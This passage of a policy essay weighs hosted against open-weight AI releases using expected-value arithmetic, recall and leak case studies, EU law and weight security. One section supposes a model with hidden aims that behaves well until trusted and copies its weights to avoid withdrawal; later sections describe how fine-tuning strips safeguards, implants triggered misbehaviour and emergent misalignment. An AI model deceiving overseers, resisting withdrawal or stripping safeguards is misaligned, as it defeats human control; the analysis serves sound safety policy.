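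The same arithmetic shows the value of waiting. At a 1% chance of a flaw and with no immediate harm, publishing the weights at once has an expected value of 18.0, so a planner who considered only publishing or not publishing would publish. But suppose the developer hosts the model for half a month first, that this trial is certain to reveal any flaw, and that the developer publishes only if none appears. The expected value rises to 35.4, so the trial avoids an expected loss of about 17.4. Publishing at once is better than never publishing but much worse than waiting, which is a simple example of Arrow and Fisher's point.

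The 2% threshold for open weights is also too generous when a good trial is available. Suppose hosting provides 80% of the benefit of open weights, because some users need to run the model on their own computers. Hosting a sound model for half a month then loses 0.1 units of benefit compared with publishing it at once. Publishing at once is better than running the trial only if the chance of a flaw is below about 1 in 17,000. Real trials miss some flaws, so the actual threshold would be higher.

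The model leaves out benefits of open weights that hosting can't provide, but doubling the monthly benefit of open weights raises their break-even chance only from 2% to 4%, still far below 60%. The result depends more on how much of the harm the developer counts. Acemoglu and Lensman show that firms tend to adopt a technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A developer that counted only a tenth of the monthly harm would think it could publish weights with a 20% chance of a flaw.

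A deeper objection is that the formula puts all benefits and harms into one unit. Sunstein argues that some losses are irreversible in the sense that they are unique, and that people don't value them on the same scale as money. His example is the extinction of a species, but a death caused by an AI model fits at least as well. Someone can still use the formula to compare a hosted release with an open one, but not to work out how many hours of saved office work make up for a death.

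### Four conditions for relying on withdrawal

Withdrawal can replace advance knowledge only if most of the harm builds up gradually. This is the difference between *h* and *k*. Some harm also continues after withdrawal, such as damage from faulty code that customers have already installed. If this harm increases the longer the model is in use, it counts as monthly harm, and prompt withdrawal still limits it.

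Someone also has to notice the flaw, and having more users often helps with that, but not always. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for side effects that become visible only with time, however many people use the technology. If a tutoring model makes children worse at long division two years later, adding a million pupils won't help anyone discover the problem much sooner.

Then the developer has to act on what it has learned. If it spends ten weeks disputing whether the flaw is serious, the time until withdrawal rises from half a month to nearly three months, and the break-even chance falls from 60% to around 20%.

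Finally, withdrawal is effective only if no working copies remain. A theft or leak of the weights would turn a hosted release into an open one, so the calculation should include the chance of a leak even if the developer never intends to publish the weights.

### A flattering chatbot

A model that flatters its users meets these conditions fairly well. The harm builds up one conversation at a time, users can see the flattery, and the developer can often restore an earlier version. OpenAI took about five days to find and remove the sycophantic GPT-4o update. With the numbers above, that response time gives a break-even chance of 82%. Premise 4 seems right for flaws like this one. Knowing beforehand would have helped, but a developer that didn't know could still limit the damage.

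If the problem were subtler, and it took six months for anyone to show that the model was encouraging bad decisions, the break-even chance would fall to 11%.

### A single catastrophic misuse

Now suppose the flaw is that the model will help a skilled person make a dangerous pathogen, and that one successful attack would cause 10,000 units of harm. The right-hand column of the table treats all of this harm as immediate, which overstates the expected harm from hosting, because the attack might not happen on the first day.

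Suppose the chance of an attack is 2% in each month that such a model is available. Publishing the weights would then cause an expected 7,200 units of harm over 36 months. If the developer hosted the model instead, and its own testers found the weakness after half a month, the expected harm would be about 100. But if the developer learned of the weakness from the first attack, hosting would prevent only the later attacks. The chance of at least one attack in 36 months is about 52%, so the expected harm would still be around 5,200.

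The benefit of hosting therefore depends heavily on whether someone finds the flaw before anyone exploits it. Monitoring is a good reason to prefer hosting, because a developer may catch an attacker during weeks of preparation, but the developer must know roughly what such preparation looks like.

A model can have both kinds of flaw, and the bar for each is different. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a hosted model has a flaw that does gradual harm, which the developer would find and remove in half a month. On the numbers above, hosting the model is still worthwhile, but only if the chance of a flaw with an immediate harm of 10,000 is below about 0.3%. The developer can wait to discover the flattery in use, but the pathogen's harm is immediate, so the developer needs good worst-case testing before hosting the model.

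Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes a separate principle for each of the two problems. Under the first, regulators facing an irreversible harm of unknown size should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. Under the second, the possibility of a catastrophe justifies special precautions against the worst case. One reason for the second principle is that regulators sometimes can't assign probabilities at all. The 0.3% above has a similar problem. A developer may be able to say that a catastrophic flaw is unlikely, but would struggle to show that the chance is 0.2% rather than 2%.

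### A model that behaves well until trusted

The hardest case for premise 4 is a model that has aims its developers would reject but behaves well until someone gives it enough authority to pursue those aims. For example, it might do careful, honest work for a year, and a bank might then let it approve large payments on its own.

A hosted trial wouldn't reveal this flaw, because misbehaving during the trial wouldn't advance the model's hidden aims. If the developer thought beforehand that there was a 1% chance of hidden aims, a clean trial should leave that estimate at 1%. In practice the developer and its customers would probably become more confident, and the model would act on its aims once they trusted it. This kind of flaw violates the assumption, made by Gans and by Acemoglu and Lensman, that no news is good news.

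When the model finally acts, the harm may be large and sudden. The model might also try to prevent its own withdrawal, for example by copying its weights to another computer. The conditions for relying on withdrawal could all fail together.

Hosting would still be better than publication. After the first bank lost its money, the developer could switch the model off everywhere else, whereas people with published weights might go on running it. But this only limits the damage after the first disaster, and doesn't justify knowing less beforehand. Some people think such a model is very unlikely to exist. They may be right, but their argument for releasing the model would then rest on the low probability of the flaw, and they would need evidence for that probability other than the model's good behaviour.

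### How understanding internals could replace fast detection

Mechanistic understanding could lower the chance that a model is released with a slow flaw, and could shorten the time it takes to find one after release.

Suppose a hosted model has a 10% chance of a gradual flaw that would normally take a year to find and remove. The break-even chance on the earlier numbers is 5.8%, so the developer shouldn't release the model. The developer could study the model's internals until it had brought the chance of a flaw below 5.8%, or build a monitor to look for internal signs of the flaw while people use the model. If the monitor cut the time until withdrawal to less than about six and a half months, release would become worthwhile even at a 10% chance of a flaw.

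Either of these would require the developer to recognise one kind of computation reliably, such as the model representing a statement as false while asserting it, but not to understand fully how the model works. But the method has to work on the flaw in question. A monitor that catches ordinary mistakes but misses deliberate deception would shorten detection time only for flaws that users would have reported anyway.

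If a model behaves well until it is trusted, mechanistic evidence may be the only evidence available before it does harm. This is a reasonable argument for requiring mechanistic understanding even of a hosted model, if people intend to give it a lot of authority. A developer that can't meet this requirement could instead limit what the model is allowed to do, so that the developer could tolerate its worst possible action.

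Hosting does give the developer more time to acquire this understanding, because the developer can keep studying the model while people use it and withdraw it if the research turns up something bad. Once it publishes the weights, it can only warn people about what it finds, so it needs this understanding before the release, when it has the least experience of the model.

### Irreversibility without serious harm

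Irreversibility alone is not a sufficient reason for a high bar. Sunstein points out that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, yet nobody concludes that wisdom teeth need special protection. He also draws a comparison with preliminary injunctions, which are court orders that stop someone from acting before the trial. Courts grant them only to prevent harm that is both serious and irreparable.

A small model that identifies birds from photographs might confuse two species of warbler, and nobody could recall its weights after publication. In the formula, if a flaw causes no immediate harm and its monthly harm is smaller than the monthly benefit, even a flawed model does more good than harm, so publication is worthwhile whatever the chance of a flaw. Under Premise 6, publishing weights should face the highest bar of any stage. This is plausible as a comparison between ways of releasing the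 same model, but it does not mean that publishing the bird model requires more understanding than hosting a model that can design pathogens.

Withholding weights causes irreversible losses too. Sunstein notes that in one sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs only one way, and that precautions against one irreversible harm can cause another. A hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company may need a model it can run on its own computers. If the developer delays publishing that model from March to June, patients who would have benefited from it in those months permanently lose that benefit.

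When a flaw could do serious harm, the loss from delaying publication is usually small compared with the risk, since a month's delay loses a month's benefit while a bad publication does damage for years. For a fairly harmless model, the loss from delay can outweigh the risk. Suppose a flaw would do 2 units of harm a month instead of 50, the monthly benefit is still 1, and half a month of laboratory testing would be certain to find the flaw. If the chance of a flaw is below about 1.4%, even that perfect test isn't worth the delay.

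## Why published or leaked weights cannot be recalled

The calculation for open weights assumed that people would keep using a flawed model for the full 36 months, whatever its developer did. This follows from the first half of premise 5, that nobody can withdraw published weights. The premise is clearly at least partly true, because a developer can't delete copies on other people's computers. But developers have occasionally tried to withdraw a model, hosting sites and governments have some power over copies, and people may stop using a flawed model on their own. Any of these could make publication less permanent than the calculation assumed.

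### How copies spread

Developers usually publish weights on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models. Anyone who downloads the files has a complete working copy and can upload it again from another account or to another site.

People also make compressed versions. Developers typically publish each weight as a 16-bit number, and compression rounds it to 8 bits, 4 bits or even fewer. The compressed model performs somewhat worse but runs on cheaper computers.

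*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted copies of models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. It found 3,471 such models on Hugging Face from January 2024 to March 2026, and 8,164 compressed versions of them, or about 2.4 per model. Most of the people who compressed the models had not made them, and only 24% of the makers also redistributed models. If a maker deletes the original, the compressed versions remain on other people's accounts and on other services, such as Ollama, a tool for running models on one's own computer. People may have a special reason to preserve these models, so the average for ordinary models could be lower.

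Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed versions. One of them, which produced 936, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. A hosting site could therefore slow the spread considerably by acting against a few accounts, though it couldn't delete files that people had already downloaded.

Derivatives are harder to trace than plain copies. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 derivatives over five generations. People made 18 of these directly from IBM's model and the other 128 from someone else's derivative. To recall them all, IBM would have to find people who had never downloaded anything from the company.

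Laufer and colleagues also found that model descriptions tend to get shorter with each generation and that licences tend to become more permissive, sometimes in conflict with the original developer's terms. Someone using a fifth-generation derivative might not know a warning about the original applies to it. However, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), only 7% of downloads go to models at least two steps removed from an original, so a warning on the original's page has some chance of reaching most other users.

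### Three models that developers took back

The clearest case of an attempted recall is Microsoft's language model WizardLM-2. On 15 April 2024, a Microsoft research team published the weights of two versions, and *Introducing WizardLM-2* promised a third within days. Microsoft deleted the published weights a few hours later. In an apology reproduced by Android Authority, the team said it hadn't released a model for months, didn't know the new release process well, and had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output.

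404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people downloaded the model and uploaded it again before Microsoft deleted it. Microsoft's team had published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute them, and Microsoft can't revoke that licence at will.

More than two years later, people were still using the model. Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, the page for one re-upload of the larger version, showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month when it was archived in July 2026. Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B GGUF* lists another account's compressed versions, which go down to 1 bit per weight. Companies that rent out access to open models also offered it, and Featherless' *WizardLM 2 8x22B* (2024) still advertised it in May 2026.

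The recall may have made the model more popular. OctoAI, a hosting company that kept serving WizardLM-2 under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", described a surge of interest from people who assumed that a withdrawn model must be unusually toxic. They were probably wrong. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* reports the kind of test that Microsoft had skipped. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 out of 100, and the published model that Microsoft had built it from scored 89.46. OctoAI had a commercial interest in a good result, but if the result is right, the recall's failure did very little harm.

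Microsoft was lucky that the model it tried to take back, whose safety it hadn't checked, turned out to be fairly harmless. If the missing test had been for help with making pathogens, and the model had failed it, people would have copied the weights just as quickly.

Meta withdrew the public demo of Galactica, a model trained on scientific text, but not the model itself. It launched the demo website in November 2022 and took it down the same week, after scientists showed that the model invented research papers and attributed them to real authors. VICE's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It’s Broken and Terrible* quotes Meta's statement that the models remained available to researchers. On 18 November, a member of staff at Hugging Face (2022) also switched off the box on the model's page that let visitors try it.

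Galactica's weights were still on Meta's own account in July 2026, with 701 downloads in the previous month, according to Hugging Face's *GALACTICA 120 B*. Taking down the demo but leaving the weights up may have been a sensible compromise. Galactica was dangerous mainly to people who believed what it wrote, and the page that offers the weights warns that the model makes things up. Removing the demo protected those people fairly well, but it would have done much less about a flaw that somebody wanted to exploit.

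In a similar case in 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's Gemma model had fabricated criminal allegations about her. Google announced on 31 October that it would remove Gemma from AI Studio, its website where developers try out models. VentureBeat's *Developers beware* reports that Google gave its reason as "to prevent confusion" and kept Gemma available through its API.

This didn't satisfy the senator. In a letter to Google's chief executive, Blackburn (2025) pointed out that developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications, and that removing Gemma from AI Studio did nothing to stop them. She also wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma, though that figure probably counts downloads, and one person can download a model many times. She told Google to shut its models down until it could control them. Google could have shut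 down Gemini, which it hosts, but not the copies of Gemma that developers had already downloaded. Users in the forum thread *Gemma 3 API not working* later reported that Google's API had stopped serving Gemma 3 as well, though anyone who had downloaded the model could still use it.

| Model | What the developer ended | What stayed available |
|---|---|---|
| Galactica (November 2022) | The public demo | The weights, on Meta's own account |
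| WizardLM-2 (April 2024) | Downloads from Microsoft | Re-uploads, compressed versions and other companies' hosted copies |
| Gemma (October 2025) | Access through AI Studio | Google's API, the weights and applications built on them |

Only Microsoft tried to withdraw the weights themselves, so the direct evidence that weights cannot be recalled is a single case. But that attempt failed under very favourable conditions, since Microsoft noticed its mistake on the first day, before most people had heard of the model.

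### How complete is the irreversibility?

A failed recall can still reduce use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove models, and considers this a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. For example, someone who wants to write abusive messages may give up after finding a dead link.

The expected-value model gives a rough estimate of how much this helps. With the earlier numbers, publishing weights breaks even at a 2% chance of a serious flaw. If somebody finds a flaw half a month after publication, hosting sites remove the model, and use falls by half for the rest of the 36 months, the break-even chance rises to about 4%. If use falls by nine-tenths instead, it rises to 15%, which is much higher but still far below the 60% for a hosted model.

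Even these figures overstate how much removing a link helps when the flaw is a dangerous capability. The people who give up when a link disappears are the least determined, and were probably the least likely to do serious harm, so a 90% fall in use could leave most of the danger in place.

Hardware also limits who can run a model once its weights are published. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August 2026, after holding them back for two weeks because the model was better than planned at finding security flaws. The full model is 1,508 gigabytes (Cornelißen 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Compressed versions appeared the same day, but the smallest is still 217 gigabytes and performs much worse. A medium version of 467 gigabytes only just fits on a computer that costs a little over €10,000.

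The need for expensive hardware keeps most people from running the largest models on their own computers. It doesn't do much to stop an organised group, which could buy the computer, rent one, or use a company that hosts open models. Small models don't need such hardware. In the sample that 10a Labs studied, the most common models had between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that runs on an ordinary laptop. Computers also tend to get cheaper, so the hardware a large model needs will probably cost less later than it did when the model was published.

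Finally, people abandon old models for better ones. Even if this ended the damage from a bad publication within a year or two, it would not change the threshold in the expected-value model. If everyone abandons a model after 12 months instead of 36, its benefits and harms both shrink by two-thirds, so the break-even chance is still 2%.

The threshold gets stricter if harmful use lasts longer than beneficial use. If ordinary users switch to something better after a year, while people who do harm with the model keep it for all 36 months, the break-even chance falls to about 0.7%. This gap seems realistic for some dangers, such as instructions for making a pathogen, which work as well in 2030 as they did in 2026. A model that can find flaws in 2026 software, by contrast, becomes less of a threat as companies fix the software.

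So the premise holds almost completely for determined users and only partly for casual ones.

### What the law can reach

Governments can force people to do things that a developer can only ask for. The EU AI Act gives the European Commission the power to request that the developer of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it (European Commission, *Article 93*). *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that a developer that ignores such a request may be fined. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026.

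In the EU AI Act, "recall" means less than it might seem to. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines recall for an AI system, which is roughly a product built around a model, but not separately for a model. A recall is any measure "aiming to achieve" the system's return to its provider or an end to its use. The definition covers systems that the provider has made available to deployers, a term that excludes people who use AI privately for non-professional purposes. The EU amended the Act in 2026 but left the definition unchanged, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*.

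On this wording, a developer could plausibly carry out a legal recall by deleting its own downloads, writing to the customers it knew about and publishing a warning. Thousands of people could still go on running the model. A court might ask for more, but it couldn't ask the developer to delete files the developer can't access.

Withdrawal under the Act may also not apply to hobbyists who re-upload a model. A withdrawal prevents a system from being made available on the market, which covers only supply in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Someone who mirrors a model for fun might argue that the activity isn't commercial.

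The law is stronger against businesses that build products on open models. National authorities can order an operator to withdraw or recall an AI system. They can also require changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people. If a company sold hospitals a diagnosis tool built on a flawed open model, an authority could order the tool's recall even though it couldn't recall the model. Since businesses account for much ordinary use, these powers could considerably reduce gradual harm, but they wouldn't stop a criminal who has the weights on a laptop.

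Speed is also a problem for regulators. WizardLM-2 spread beyond Microsoft's control in an afternoon, while *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes a process in which officials first demand documents, then evaluate the model, and only then request measures. The office has said that it prefers to start with informal dialogue. Christoph also considers it badly understaffed and cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

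Export controls depend even more on timing. The US order of June 2026 took effect within hours because Anthropic held the only authorised copies of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and could stop serving them. Once a developer has published a model, foreigners can get it elsewhere, so requiring an export licence no longer keeps it from them. A US rule of January 2025 reflected this by restricting the export of certain closed weights but not published ones, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. The next administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

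Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The most obvious chokepoint is before publication, but an article in Just Security objects that developers would then have to check the identity of everyone who wanted an open model. According to the article, this would destroy the open access that makes such models useful and do little about domestic misuse. In practice, an export control on open weights is therefore close to a ban on publishing them.

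A control may also fail because people can get something similar elsewhere. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, thinks this is why the June order lasted less than three weeks. That dispute was about hosted models with comparable rivals, but once a model's weights are published, people can get the same model elsewhere.

### Leaks and thefts of weights

A developer can lose control of its weights through a leak as well as by publishing them. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) groups leaks with open releases because in both cases the developer can't decommission the systems that other people build with the weights.

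The best-known leak is of LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta offered the weights to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, somebody posted them on the message board 4chan for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but programmers were soon running LLaMA on laptops. In July, Meta published its successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

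LLaMA was a gated download, which is a fragile way to restrict access because any one recipient can leak the weights. Suppose a developer gives the weights to 500 researchers, and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking them. The chance that at least one leaks them is over 99%. If each researcher's chance is only 0.1%, the overall chance is still about 39%. With that many holders, a developer has to assume that the weights will probably get out eventually.

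Weights can also leak when only a small group has access to them. In January 2024, a compressed version of a model from the French developer Mistral appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

Theft is the main danger for a model that stays on the developer's own computers. Publicly known cases are a poor guide to how often this happens, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, so the developer may not notice. A developer that does notice has reasons to keep quiet, and so does a government that has obtained a rival country's model.

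Without good statistics, people usually describe security by the kind of attacker it could stop. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, proposed five security levels and illustrated each with a rough estimate of the attacker's resources.

| Security level | Attackers it would probably stop | Illustrative resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
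| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The RAND researchers thought that a developer would probably need help from national security agencies to reach level 5.

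Developers' commitments to protect weights fall well short of stopping every attacker. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced a security standard meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders. The standard explicitly excluded states that target the company specifically and the most sophisticated insiders. One of its measures limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because weights are very large files, a thief would need a long time to copy them, which gives the company a better chance of noticing.

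Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework used RAND's security levels directly, recommending roughly level 2 for a model that could give significant help with weapons of mass destruction and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. Level 2 seems low for the weapons risk, because a terrorist group with a million dollars would be well beyond the attackers that level is meant to stop.

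The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models requires signatories to protect the weights of their riskiest models until they publish or securely delete them. It exempts any model less capable than one anybody can already download. This is reasonable, since a thief would gain little from stealing such a model.

### Copying a model through its outputs

Someone can also copy some of a model's abilities without getting its weights, by sending the hosted model many questions and training a different model to produce similar answers. AI researchers call this distillation.

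In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 examples of instructions and responses, and fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on them. The project cost less than $600. In a small comparison, their model, Alpaca, did about as well as OpenAI's at following simple instructions. The researchers soon took down Alpaca's public demo, partly because of safety concerns, but left the training examples and code online.

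In 2026 some US officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American models, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. If the allegations are true, some capabilities of the models that American developers keep on their own servers are already available in models anyone can download.

Distilling a model is less serious than stealing its weights, because the distilled model only imitates the original using answers collected from it. If the developer's filters block answers about nerve agents, those answers won't be in the training data, although the underlying chemistry knowledge may partly carry over. Withdrawing the hosted model also stops further copying, whereas stolen weights are a complete copy from the start.

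### Adding leaks to the calculation

The expected-value model can include leaks. In the earlier formula, a flawed hosted model stays in use for *d* months, until the developer withdraws it. Now let *L* be the chance that the weights get out. If they do, people can use the model for all *T* months. The expected time in use is therefore

(1 − L)d + LT

and this replaces *d* in the formula. The table uses the same invented numbers as before, with no immediate harm.

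| Chance that the weights leak | Break-even chance of a flaw, withdrawal after half a month | Break-even chance, withdrawal after 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 82% |
| 1% | 46% | 58% |
| 5% | 24% | 27% |
| 20% | 9% | 9% |
| 100% (same as publishing) | 2% | 2% |

Even a small chance of a leak removes much of the advantage of hosting. If that chance is 5%, the developer needs to be 76% confident that the model has no serious flaw, compared with 40% if a leak were impossible. Testing before release also becomes more valuable. If the chance of a flaw is 1%, a perfect test is worth about 1.1 units with a 5% chance of a leak, compared with 0.25 with none.

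The right-hand column shows that fast withdrawal can't make up for poor security. With no risk of a leak, cutting the time to withdrawal from half a month to five days raises the break-even chance by 22 percentage points. The same cut adds only 3 points with a 5% risk and almost nothing with a 20% risk. A developer in that position would do better to spend money guarding the weights than finding flaws faster.

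The same formula covers distillation. If there is a 50% chance that somebody distils the flawed model, and the imitation does a tenth as much harm and a tenth as much good, this affects the threshold as much as a 5% chance of a leak would.

The formula assumes that people would use a leaked model as much, and as harmfully, as the hosted one. This exaggerates the problem for a flaw like flattery. Hardly anyone would go to the trouble of running stolen weights to be flattered, and most users would stay with the developer's corrected version. For such flaws, the benefit of hosting is nearly as large as the original calculation suggested.

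For dangerous capabilities, the assumption is probably too optimistic. The relevant *L* is the chance of a leak if the model has the flaw, and people want to steal a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers. In the earlier pathogen example, the expected harm was about 100 units if the developer found the weakness and withdrew the model after half a month, and 7,200 if it published the weights. A 5% chance of a leak raises the first figure to about 455, mostly because of the harm a leak would cause.

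### What security a hosted stage must show

A developer that wants to deploy a model while knowing less about it, because it can withdraw the model later, should therefore have to show that the weights will not leak. With these numbers, a 1.4% chance of a leak adds about as much expected exposure as the half month it takes to find and remove a flaw. To keep the break-even chance at 50%, the developer would need to keep the chance of a leak below about 0.7%.

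An estimate of the chance that weights will leak has to cover the whole time they exist. A developer that withdraws a flawed model normally keeps the file, and a thief could take it a year later. The developer should either delete withdrawn weights or guard them as carefully as those of a model in use. The estimate should also include everyone else who holds a copy, such as cloud companies and business partners. If three organisations each have a 2% chance of leaking the weights, the combined chance is almost 6%.

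The level of security should depend on who would want to steal the model. Level 2 may be enough for a customer-service chatbot whose worst fault is giving bad advice. If criminals could use a model to make a lot of money or do serious damage, its developer should be able to show that it meets level 3, with outside experts testing the defences. If a leading state would make stealing the model a priority, even level 4 isn't enough.

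It would be very hard to prove that the chance of a theft is 0.7% rather than 5%, particularly if the thief is a state. A developer that can't prove this may still have good reasons to host the model, since risking a leak is better than publishing the weights. But it should first find out how much harm someone could do with the weights and no filters, because otherwise it might learn this only after the weights were stolen.

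## What modification by others does to knowledge of a model

The second half of premise 5 is that nobody can stop others from altering published weights. This is literally true, because anyone with the file and a suitable computer can train the model further. It is harder to determine how much of what a developer knew about the original still holds for the altered versions.

Suppose a developer has established that its model refuses to help with nerve agents, has little knowledge of virology and has no hidden aims. These findings are about one set of weights, which anyone who downloads the model can change within a day. Before publication, the developer therefore needs to understand the original model and every derivative that somebody could make from it. The range of possible derivatives depends on what people can spend. A hobbyist with $20 can change how a model responds to requests, while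 a government with $20 million can train it in entirely new subjects.

Modification by others can easily invalidate what is known about how a model tends to behave. Knowledge of what the model is able to do stays accurate for longer, though not indefinitely.

### Side effects of ordinary fine-tuning

Most people who fine-tune a model don't want to make it dangerous, but they can do so by accident. Qi and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence of this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned a small chat version of Meta's Llama 2 on the Alpaca dataset, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers. The share of harmful answers it gave to harmful requests rose from 0.3% before fine-tuning to about 16% after.

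Deliberate attacks worked better. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, was enough to break the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI hosted the model, and the researchers modified it through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Hosting therefore doesn't automatically prevent modification, though OpenAI could still delete the altered version.

Those were 2023 models, and safeguards have improved since. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested a much stronger one, circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful material scrambles its internal processing. They used it to suppress a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, then fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological weapons. The safeguard quickly stopped working, probably because training on Wikipedia does nothing to maintain it, so each update to the weights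 can weaken it slightly.

Fine-tuning can also introduce a problem that the original model did not have. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. Afterwards, the model's answers sometimes included malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming and claims that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

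When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared, even though the assistant still wrote insecure code. The subject of the training data therefore doesn't determine what else will change, which makes side effects hard to predict. In another version of the experiment, the model misbehaved only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Someone who tested that derivative without knowing the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

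The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites this kind of result as evidence that fine-tuning for one harmful purpose can affect behaviour in unrelated contexts. Very few people fine-tune a model to secretly write insecure code, so we can't infer much from the experiment about how often this happens by accident. But popular models have many derivatives, and IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146. If each had an independent 1% chance of a serious side effect, the chance that at least one had it would be about 77%.

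This kind of accident is usually less dangerous than publishing a flawed original, because it affects only the people who use that derivative. The person who made the derivative can also test it. But its users can rely on the original developer's tests less than they might think.

### How little it takes to remove a safeguard

According to Casper and colleagues, state-of-the-art safety training has consistently failed within dozens of fine-tuning steps when someone trains the model to defeat it. Each step is one update to the weights after the model has processed a small batch of examples.

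Researchers who propose defences designed specifically to resist tampering often report that these withstand attacks using thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best last only several hundred steps. This is unsurprising, since people testing their own defence mostly try the attacks they designed it to resist. Defences that last longer also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

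Developers have also tried "unlearning", or training a finished model to remove some of its knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* estimates that training on dozens of examples can undo current tamper-resistant training within minutes.

Besides fine-tuning models, people merge them, delete some of their weights, or compress them, and researchers have shown that all of these changes can weaken safeguards. Compression is particularly relevant because many people who run an open model at home use a compressed version that its developer never tested. Casper and colleagues note that nobody has yet systematically studied attacks other than fine-tuning against defences designed to resist tampering.

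They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make harmful fine-tuning burdensome enough. If they are right, a developer that publishes weights should treat its model's refusals as temporary.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

A developer can test the worst derivatives it knows how to make, as well as the original model. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work.

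They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, access to specialist data and a computing budget of several million dollars, who could train gpt-oss much further but couldn't build an equivalent model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained two more derivatives, one on biology with access to a web browser and the other on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

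| Test | gpt-oss as released | After worst-case fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about making biological threats | 0%, because it refused | Above the human expert baseline of about 20% |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Below the expert baseline of 54% | Still below it |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Below o3, an OpenAI hosted model | Slightly higher, but within the margin of error and still below o3 |
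| Simulated attacks on whole networks, without hints | 0% | 0% |

The biology derivative improved substantially on many tests, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable. Neither change helped much on the hacking tasks. The original model had never refused them, and the derivative rarely used its browser. Its failures usually came from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

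OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned models did not reach its "High" level of capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. In biology, a model at that level could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. This conclusion and a comparison with other open models contributed to the decision to publish.

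Testing modified versions of gpt-oss gave OpenAI a much better basis for its decision than a refusal rate would have. The released version would have scored zero on the written questions about biological threats, while one of its derivatives outscored human experts. OpenAI wanted to publish the model, so its conclusion should be read with some caution, but it used its best training methods to attack its own model, and few outside groups could have done so as effectively.

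Wallace and colleagues point out several ways a real attacker might do better. Their training sets were fairly small, and the hacking set included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only basic tools. They also didn't try extensive further training on text, such as the material on dangerous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, which they acknowledge might have made the model more capable.

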